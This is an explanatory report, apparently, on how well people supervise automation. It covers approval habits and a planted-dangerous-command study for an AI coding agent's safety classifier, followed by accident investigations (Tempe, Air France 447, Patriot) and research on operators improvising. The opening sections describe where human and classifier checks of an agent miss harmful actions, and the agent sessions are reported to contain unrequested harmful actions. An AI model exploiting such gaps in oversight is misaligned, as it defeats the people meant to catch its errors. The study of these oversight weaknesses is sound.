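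Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), found that new users let a software agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Blockchain News. They did so in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

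The growth in auto-approval looks like the complacency psychologists found in the laboratory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

The increase in interruptions supports a more favourable interpretation. Experienced users may know which actions need watching, let the rest go ahead and step in when the agent makes a mistake. Reviewing fewer actions does not necessarily mean they have become careless.

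However, part of the increase in interruptions may follow from the change in settings. A user who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, which is logged as a refusal. After switching to auto-approval, the same user has to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users caught fewer mistakes overall. Anthropic also notes that some users may have always wanted the agent to have more independence and only later learned how to change the default. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who disliked the agent have probably stopped using it.

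In later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to perform individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. This fits the idea that users concentrate on decisions where their judgement matters. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, which would be little evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

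The 97% figure is also ambiguous, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless and useful. Researchers can't separate attention from habit without knowing how many of the approved commands users should have refused.

Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some of these commands. Some rules, such as one allowing any Python program, were broad enough to let the agent do almost anything. A user may write such a rule for one safe project and forget that it still applies to the next.

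### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also ran a controlled study to address the gap in the logs. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

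Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with a habit of approving requests, and with the laboratory finding that people miss rare targets. It is less clear how much of the decline the earlier requests caused. Unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been those who clicked fastest.

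In the published counts, the testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If human and classifier errors were independent, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too. As with the two control-room supervisors, the second check added less than expected from its own success rate.

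The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to developers at work. The testers were not protecting their own files or their employer's systems, so they risked little by approving commands. A developer who knows a project may spot an odd command sooner, though one in a hurry may not look at all. The comparison also omits the rate of false alarms, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic paid for the study, reported it and used it to argue for its own product.

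Anthropic supplemented the study with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and another AI model graded them. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it. The flagged sessions are weaker evidence than the planted commands, though both favor auto mode.

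In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced it would extend this to most Claude apps. Future figures on auto-approval will therefore be weaker evidence of what users choose. They will also be harder to compare with earlier figures, because having a classifier check each action is different from having no check.

Claude Code still returns to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This handover is difficult because the user may not have reviewed a command for weeks, and the commands now waiting for approval come from an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the classifier flagged as risky. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which assumes that they can recognise which changes are high-stakes.

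### More code and the same revert rate

Developers can supervise an agent by approving its commands, but they can also let it finish and then review the result. The result is usually a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can examine before merging it into the shared code. A team can later revert, or undo, a merged change.

Suppose a company tells its developers to use AI, and they then produce twice as many pull requests, while their colleagues merge the same share as before and later revert the same share. The favourable interpretation is that reviewers have kept up with twice as much work.

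If reviewers had begun carelessly approving changes that quickly broke the product, teams would probably have reverted a larger share of changes, so the flat revert rate is some evidence against this kind of failure. But a constant share of a larger total still means more failures. If teams had reverted 2 of 100 pull requests before, they would now revert 4 of 200 over the same period.

Counting reverts also misses many of the errors that review should catch. A team may repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, and a security flaw may stay in the code for years before anyone notices. Code can also be needlessly hard to maintain without causing a failure that would prompt a revert. A constant merge rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, because it could also come from reviewers who approve almost everything out of habit. To find out whether reviewers had become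 less thorough, researchers could plant known faults in pull requests and count how many of them the reviewers catch before and after developers start using AI.

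## Accident investigations of failed handovers

Company logs can show that a person pressed a button or approved an action, but rarely why. After a serious accident, investigators can recover recordings, camera footage and training files, and sometimes reconstruct a failed handover to within a fraction of a second. They can then separate what the operator did from what the design, staffing and training had made likely.

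### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and video of the operator. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

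| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; car plans to steer round it | Looking down |
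| 1.2 | Car predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that the object was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

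Uber had chosen to hold back braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the operator was supposed to notice the hazard unaided. If the maximum braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to lessen the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the driving experiments, which was too late to serve as a takeover request.

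Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track.

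The operator would still have had time to act if she had been watching. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The lower figure counts from when the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and allows about two seconds for stopping. That figure seems cautious, because a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. A driver 243 feet from the pedestrian could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking and still stopped short of her. Level 2 drivers in the takeover experiments needed 1.62 seconds on average, but they were reacting to an alarm. Some attentive drivers would probably have braked too late to stop, but early enough to hit the pedestrian more slowly.

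The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, with no consequences. Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds when the system signalled that it was disengaging, so she would have passed a test that measured only her response to takeover requests.

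Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second person might not have seen the pedestrian in time, but the operator would have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. They must have known the risk was real, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones in the previous year.

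Two of the four assumptions, availability and skill, held. The operator was in her seat, had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue. However, her attention to the road failed, as did the discipline Uber was relying on to maintain it.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, traces the start of the emergency to ice crystals that probably blocked the probes measuring airspeed. The computers received inconsistent readings and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls.

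| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | His colleague notices that the speed readings are wrong |
| 31 s | The speed display on the left becomes valid again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
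| 97 s | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops, though the aircraft is still stalled |
| About 130 s | The pilot lowers the nose and the warning starts again |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. This pilot instead made mostly nose-up inputs, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet.

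The pilot said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, so the handover was excellent by the usual measure of takeover time. But the aircraft left the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly within about a minute, and the stall became harder to escape with every second. The crew had more than four minutes before impact, but an ordinary correction would have worked only during a much shorter period.

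The pilots' instruments gave contradictory information. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot which way to steer, reappeared four seconds before the continuous stall warning and indicated a slight climb. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action appeared to make things worse. BEA thinks he may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, partly because he mistook the shaking of a stall for the effect of high speed. He may also have believed that an Airbus can't stall. That belief has some basis in normal flight, when the computers limit the wing's angle to the airflow, but this protection was lost when the speed readings became invalid.

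The crew didn't apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which called for switching off the flight director. The pilots were working hard on a problem they had misunderstood, unlike a driver who breaks procedure by watching television at the wheel. BEA describes their cooperation as willing but chaotic.

The crew's training had left them poorly prepared. In 1997 the captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator session that also covered flight at 35,000 feet. Both copilots had practised the unreliable airspeed procedure during the 2008–09 training season, but BEA found that neither had practised it, or flown by hand, at high altitude in training. A nose-up angle that suits take-off can quickly slow an aircraft in the thin air at high altitude. The pilot briefly held an angle close to the one in the stall procedure for take-off, and BEA suggests that he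 was recalling a figure he had memorised for a different phase of flight.

BEA also reports that the safety model relied on crews to recognise an approaching stall within seconds and recall a response learned in their first hours of flying, although they might meet the situation only a few times in a career. This is an especially demanding form of the skill assumption, and from Bainbridge's argument we would expect it to fail.

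The flight had an extra pilot because of its length, but the captain never formally said who was in charge while he rested. He implicitly left command to the less experienced copilot, who had 2,936 flying hours compared with his colleague's 6,547. After the disconnection, the more experienced copilot began to lead without either of them saying so, and calling the captain took much of his attention. During the most critical minute, only two of the three pilots were in the cockpit, and they didn't share a plan. The captain then arrived in a noisy cockpit without having seen how the emergency began.

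### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies each object on its radar, for example as friendly or hostile, using its speed, position, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. In semi-automatic mode, the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it.

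A British military inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their display showed an anti-radar missile heading for them, and the aircraft did not answer the identification signal. Waiting for better information would have seemed dangerous because, if the display was right, the missile was about to hit them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace the operators' trust in the Patriot system to the Army's choices. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures,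 including unsuitable displays and software.

In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified target. The approval step gave no protection because the person's main evidence was the machine's classification. These operators were available and, as far as the published accounts show, awake. They reacted quickly and trusted the system, as their training had taught them to. They lacked the skill of recognizing when the classification might be wrong, which drills in fast reactions don't teach.

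The US Navy uses a similar system, Aegis, in a different way. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. They are taught that the identification equipment may malfunction. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the human. The contrast has limits, though, because under a 1991 Navy manual, crews are to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get a correct reply.

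Human judgement didn't prevent an earlier disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. Patriot and Aegis show that organisations can divide the same work very differently between people and software, but comparing them doesn't establish which division is safer, because the threats differed and nobody has published the number of correct decisions under each.

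### Crashes in ordinary drivers' cars

Owners of Level 2 cars do much the same job as the Tempe operator, but without her training. The NTSB had already included inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert those who weren't.

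Kahn and colleagues describe a later NHTSA review of nearly 1,000 crashes reported to involve Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged.

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved motorways, already had the kind of safeguard NTSB wanted, a camera that monitors the driver's face and triggers a warning if the driver looks away for too long. In February and March 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. NTSB investigated both crashes.

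In the BlueCruise crashes, as at Tempe, software controlled the car and a person had to catch what it missed. But Uber's supervisors seldom watched the recordings from its camera, whereas Ford's camera was meant to check drivers during the trip. The explanation for Tempe, that nobody was checking the driver, therefore can't simply be applied to the BlueCruise crashes. A camera can detect where a driver's eyes are pointing, but a driver can look straight at a car in the dark without realising that it has stopped, much as some people in the laboratory looked at contradictory readings without taking them in.

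### How hindsight shapes an investigation

Accident investigators already know the outcome, and hindsight bias makes missed warnings look clearer than they were at the time. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical event turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told did. Those who had been told were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

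In one test during the Tempe investigation, police drove the car towards an officer holding a bicycle, under the same lighting as in the crash, and the driver reported seeing her from 637 feet away. But the driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew to look for someone. The test showed that a pedestrian was visible at that distance, but it did not show that an unprepared driver at 44 mph would have noticed her. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is more useful because it accounts for the car's speed and where drivers normally look on a bend.

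Investigators have little direct evidence of what operators were thinking. In the case of Air France 447, BEA had to infer the pilots' beliefs from their recorded words and control movements. It based its suggestion that the pilot feared excessive speed partly on his saying that he had "the impression we have speed" and partly on his reducing thrust. This evidence is reasonable, but BEA also offers several other explanations for the same actions and usually describes them only as possible. A timeline that puts the stall warning on its own line can also mislead, because the pilots heard the warning among other alarms, voices and aircraft noise.

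NTSB is more definite about the Tempe operator, calling her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This may be right, but her show began streaming at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so nothing the automation did on that trip could have led her to start it. She may have become complacent over earlier trips or been willing to break the rule from the start. Old recordings of her from the inward-facing camera might have helped settle this, but NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any before the crash.

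The files also leave out most successes. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but no one has published how often an operator braked for a pedestrian whom the software had misjudged. As with the low-speed remote-driving collisions, nobody can calculate an error rate without that number. A single crash with a distracted operator also doesn't show how much distraction raises the risk. The Tempe operator was looking down for about a third of the trip, so she had about a one-in-three chance of looking down at any random moment. The evidence that distraction contributed to the crash is the timeline, which shows that she missed a hazard she could have seen.

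In its investigation of Air France 447, BEA partly avoided the problem of relying on a single accident by also studying earlier flights on which Airbus crews lost their speed readings in cruise and survived. Those crews had often doubted the stall warning too, so doubting it can't by itself explain the crash.

Investigations provide stronger evidence when they test a design's assumption that something won't happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that a trained, rested operator can miss a pedestrian, or that three qualified pilots can fail to recognise a stall, but it can't show how often such failures occur during handovers.

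### Blaming the operator

Both boards say that they don't assign blame, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. But readers can easily take the NTSB's statement of probable cause for Tempe as a ranking of guilt, because it begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road and lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of precautions against complacency afterwards, as contributing factors.

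The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators in such systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had only limited control over, and so protects the technology and its makers. Air France 447 is one of her examples. The Patriot crews also fit the description, since they could be held responsible for trusting a classification that the Army had trained them to trust.

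The opposing argument is that accepting the job creates real duties. Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch video while driving. Uber banned phones and was paying the operator to watch the road. Putting down a phone takes no unusual skill, and doing so would probably have prevented the death or at least reduced the force of the impact.

Arizona prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Another prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The conviction supports the view that a safety operator has legal duties even when software is driving. But because the case ended in a plea, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

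Much of the dispute is about whether people can reliably do what the job requires. Anyone can refrain from streaming television at work, but watching a road for hours while almost nothing goes wrong is much harder, and the laboratory evidence suggests that even conscientious people will sometimes fail. The Tempe operator can therefore be blamed for using the phone, but that does not excuse Uber, which should have expected lapses of attention even from operators who followed the rules.

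The argument for shared responsibility also applies when people blame only the machine. Kahn and colleagues observe that the public often blames the software when an autonomous vehicle crashes, but they argue that human misuse has to be considered too. They also quote David Zipper, a transport researcher, who objects to the widely repeated claim that human error causes 94% of American road crashes because it implies that only road users could have prevented them. In Tempe, the operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Uber could probably have prevented it by leaving Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

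## Studies of improvised action by operators

An improvised action is a step that neither the procedures nor the system's design provided for. Designers who keep a person in the system to deal with the unforeseen are relying on improvised action, even if their own rules forbid it. Crews have saved aircraft by departing from instructions that didn't fit the situation. Other cases suggest that handovers would be safer if operators did as instructed. The Tempe operator broke a rule by watching a show at the wheel, and the pilots of Air France 447 never applied the procedure for their emergency.

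### Two models of procedures

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two models of how procedures produce safety. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and following it mostly means matching the situation to the right checklist. Organisations become safer by teaching procedures and making sure people follow them. In the second, procedures are resources that people use with judgement, because no procedure can specify every circumstance in which it applies. Organisations become safer by finding out why practice differs from procedures and by training people to judge when and how to adapt them.

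Supporters of the first model can cite a study for an aircraft manufacturer, which named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that such studies work backwards from accidents, when deviations may be just as common before safe outcomes. If crews deviated from some procedure on, say, 60% of all flights, investigators would find deviations on about 60% of accident flights even if deviating made no difference to safety.

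Following every rule can make a job impossible, which is why workers in labour disputes sometimes "work to rule". An airline mechanic may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults, without the right tools nearby. Supervisors take the mechanic's signature as proof that the work followed the procedure, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite the lack of time and tools.

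Operators can fail in two ways, by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation or by attempting an adaptation that doesn't work. Dekker calls this a double bind, because people may blame them either way. His example is a passenger aircraft that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the copilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, while the captain insisted on completing the checklists first. The crew didn't know how badly the fire had damaged the aircraft or how much time they had, and the crash doesn't show that the copilot's plan would have worked.

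The trade-off can be written as a threshold. If a mistaken departure from procedure costs C_D and mistaken compliance costs C_F, departing is the better choice once the probability that the procedure is wrong exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_D}{C_D + C_F}$$

If both mistakes carry a penalty of 10 points, the threshold is 50%. If management then punishes mistaken departures, adding 20 points to C_D for the crew without changing the danger, the crew will wait until they are 75% sure, and becoming surer takes time they may not have. This is Dekker's argument against enforcing procedures more strictly. He also warns against giving people more freedom without the skill to use it, since they would then attempt more adaptations that fail. He describes an airline-training idea called "controlled shedding", in which pilots practise which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded. But he acknowledges that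 researchers still know little about how to teach people to adapt well.

### Emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms

The same disagreement exists over nuclear emergency procedures, which guide crews by plant readings so that crews don't have to work out the cause of a fault. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes three views of how closely crews should follow the procedures.

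| View of the procedures | Role of the operators | Response if operators act on their own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| They give detailed guidance for every contingency | Read the plant's state and do as directed | Rewrite the procedures to cover the gap |
| They don't cover everything, but following them prevents core damage | The same, even if the result is slower or less than ideal | Retrain the operators to comply more closely |
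| They give a systematic approach that needs operators' knowledge | Understand the purpose of each step and adapt it if necessary | Train operators to make such decisions well |

The first two views fit Dekker's first model, and the third view fits his second model. The second view is harder to dismiss than the first because its supporters admit that procedures have gaps. They accept some delay because they fear that an operator's improvisation could do more damage.

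A 1993 event at the Palo Verde plant illustrates a gap in a procedure. A tube in a steam generator had ruptured, and the procedure relied on radiation alarms to identify this fault. The crew reached the relevant step twice, and the alarms were not on either time. Their training had encouraged them to follow procedures strictly, and at first they did. They then realised what had happened and chose a different procedure, which dealt with the leak and gave them another chance to diagnose it.

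This event inspired one of the complicated scenarios that 14 Swedish crews faced in the international benchmarking project at Halden. Nine of the crews departed from the route the procedures specified. According to Massaiu, crews that made their own decisions mostly succeeded across the complicated scenarios, while those that strictly followed the procedures mostly failed, typically by missing a time limit.

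Some analysts attributed this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures, so the Halden researchers then tested five crews from three American plants, where the norm is strict compliance. In one scenario, the procedures gave no way to isolate a coolant leak. Massaiu lists 13 checks and actions beyond the procedures, such as sending someone to inspect the area. One crew took 12 of these steps and another took only one. In another scenario, the reactor lost its normal cooling. The two strictest crews spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling it with emergency injection, while the others spent 57 to 96 minutes. Only those two crews cooled the reactor so fast that they risked damaging its vessel.

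These results favor flexibility, but the researchers designed the American scenarios so that literal compliance would leave important tasks undone. The results show that rigid crews do badly when procedures are inadequate, but not how often procedures are inadequate. Poor understanding may also cause some of the strictness. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them.

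A third study, of six Swedish crews, counted every intentional action that the current step did not call for. About 60% of these actions improved the plant's safety. How often a crew improvised was unrelated to its overall performance, but crews whose improvisations succeeded more often tended to perform better. The researchers attributed the poor decisions mainly to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

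Whether 60% is a good rate depends on how much the helpful actions gained and how much the others lost. If each helpful action gained one point and each of the others lost two, improvising would lose an average of 0.2 points per action. A fair comparison would also require knowing what the same crews would have achieved by following the procedure at those moments.

### Qantas 32

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. It found that the crews had either adapted an existing rule to unusual circumstances or worked out a new solution to a problem for which no rule existed.

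On 4 November 2010, about four minutes after Qantas flight 32 left Singapore, one of the Airbus A380's four engines broke apart. Debris damaged the left wing, the fuel system, the hydraulics and the controls of another engine. The aircraft's fault display began listing failures and the steps to take for each. Because the aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, the crew circled near the airport and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures.

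The crew followed most of the relevant instructions but considered each before acting on it. As fuel leaked from the left wing, the display showed an instruction to correct the imbalance by transferring fuel from the undamaged right wing. The crew refused because a pilot had gone into the cabin and seen the leak. The software had correctly detected an imbalance, but its remedy made sense only if the left wing could hold the fuel.

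The crew also needed to know whether they could stop on the runway, because the aircraft was about 50 tons above its maximum landing weight. The landing software couldn't produce an answer until the pilots realised that the calculation was based on a wet runway and changed this to dry. It then calculated that they would stop with 330 feet to spare. On the approach, the captain set two engines to balanced thrust and used a third to control speed. The autopilot disconnected twice, the second time at about 800 feet, and he flew the rest by hand. None of the 469 people aboard was hurt.

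The captain was in a good position for that last takeover. He had spent more than an hour learning how the damaged aircraft behaved, and unlike a driver who has been watching a film, he was already following events closely. The flight also had five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there to check the others' work. Sarter and colleagues point out that extra pilots helped the normal crew of two in half of the 14 accidents. Qantas 32 is therefore weak evidence about what a lone operator could improvise in ten seconds.

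Dekker's objection to accident studies also applies to this report. Choosing flights because the crew rescued them guarantees finding successful improvisation. Sarter and colleagues partly address this by comparing three of the flights, all of which lost power in both engines, with two that ended much worse. In one of the worse cases, TransAsia flight 235 in 2015, an engine lost power shortly after take-off and the pilots shut down the working one without cross-checking each other. Of the 58 people aboard, 43 died. Communication was good in the three better cases and poor in the other two, but the five flights also differed in altitude, aircraft and luck.

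### NASA's comparison of interventions with accidents

Rescues are too rare to show how much people contribute to safety in general. For the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues therefore looked at ordinary flights. They argue that the industry collects a lot of data on errors but very little on the actions that keep flights uneventful. Pilots and controllers rarely report such actions because they consider adapting to small disturbances part of the job.

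Holbrook illustrated the imbalance with a calculation that Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, sets out in full. Between 2007 and 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents. Studies implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. The ratio of flights with a managed malfunction to accidents involving human error is then

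$$\frac{0.20 \times 243{,}999{,}612}{0.80 \times 388} \approx \frac{48.8\text{ million}}{310} \approx 157{,}000$$

*Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, from the British pilots' union BALPA, repeats the result as an estimate of how many times pilots intervene to keep flights safe for every error that contributes to an accident. Holbrook himself more accurately presented it as a thought experiment.

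The numerator includes every malfunction that needed the crew's attention. Holbrook and colleagues note that crews recover seamlessly in most cases, but some of these faults would presumably have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. The denominator includes errors only if the flight ended in an accident, so it omits all the errors that crews caught or got away with. Both choices raise the ratio of human successes to failures.

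A fairer comparison would set accidents prevented against accidents caused. The number prevented depends on how many malfunctions would have led to an accident if the crew had done nothing.

| Malfunctions that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented | For comparison: accidents involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 310 |
| 1 in a million | 49 | 310 |

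If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have become an accident if pilots had not managed it, then pilots prevented more accidents by managing malfunctions than their errors contributed to. This seems likely because the required rate is so low, but the data don't establish it.

Even this comparison does not measure pilots against an alternative. An airline deciding whether to replace pilots with software would need to know how often the software would have handled the same malfunctions and how many new ones it would introduce, and the calculation includes neither number. Barshi also gives a higher ratio, 628,865 to 1, by crediting human capabilities with every flight that ended without an accident. This is just the number of safe flights per accident, so a fully automated fleet with the same record would have the same ratio.

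NASA's evidence is stronger on how often flights depart from the plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4% fully matched the published arrival route and heights. They leave open why the others didn't. Pilots may have been avoiding storms, and air traffic controllers told some of them to deviate, so the figure doesn't measure how often pilots improvised. Still, software that expects every flight to follow the published route and heights would be wrong about most of them.

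### The Mir collision

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was docking an uncrewed Progress cargo craft by remote control. Progress craft normally docked automatically, but the Russian space programme was testing manual docking to reduce its reliance on the automatic equipment, which came from Ukraine.

Tsibliyev steered the Progress using video from its onboard camera, but the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. The automatic system's radar was off for the test, so he judged distance and speed largely from the station's size on his screen. His two crewmates looked for the craft through the windows. By the time they saw it, it was close and moving too fast. It struck the Spektr module, which began to lose air.

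The crew had lived through a fire and months of equipment failures. Tsibliyev was tired, sleeping badly, and had been away from the simulators on Earth since February. He was available, but there were good reasons to question his alertness and skill, and the display would have made the task hard even for a rested pilot.

Before the collision, planners on the ground departed from normal practice by replacing a working automatic procedure with a manual one and leaving the commander to make up for the missing information. The collision is therefore a poor example of an operator ignoring the rules. The crew's improvisation afterwards helped save the station. Cables running through the hatchway prevented them from closing off Spektr, so they disconnected or cut the cables and sealed the module before too much air escaped.

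### Novelty, shortcuts and misuse

The Qantas 32 crew, a mechanic who uses a workaround and a driver who disables a safeguard all depart from procedure, but these departures have different causes and call for different responses.

| | Improvisation under novelty | Routine shortcut | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The procedure doesn't fit the situation | The procedure is slow or seems unnecessary | A safeguard blocks something the person wants to do |
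| Example | Refusing to pump fuel into a leaking wing | Finishing a repair without the prescribed tool | Hanging a weight on a steering wheel |
| What the person learns | Often whether it worked, within minutes or hours | That nothing went wrong this time | That the safeguard is easy to avoid |
| Useful response | Training in judgement and knowledge of the system | Changing the rule or providing the missing time and tools | Better sensing and enforcement |

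A shortcut can begin as a sensible adaptation. Dekker explains that organisations often write rules for the worst case, so on most days people can safely do less than the rules require. Each success makes the new practice look normal, and the next departure is again only a small step. Managers can easily measure the time saved but not the safety lost. Similarly, when a developer gives a software agent standing permission to run commands, every harmless session makes the permission seem safer.

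Deliberate misuse is harder to defend. Sellers have offered weights that imitate a resting hand in cars that check attention through the steering wheel. In 2018 NHTSA told the maker of one such device, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it to American drivers. The drivers who learned to satisfy Tesla's reminders with a nudge still had to respond to them, whereas a driver with a weight on the wheel could be asleep without the car issuing a warning.

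A mechanic's shortcut usually helps the employer get the aircraft out on time, whereas a steering-wheel weight serves only the driver's convenience and puts other people at risk. But poor design can increase demand for such devices. An attentive driver might buy one to stop false alarms like those in the study of Tesla drivers. A more accurate sensor would remove that reason for buying a weight, but some drivers would still want one so they could watch a film.

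### How improvisation affects the software

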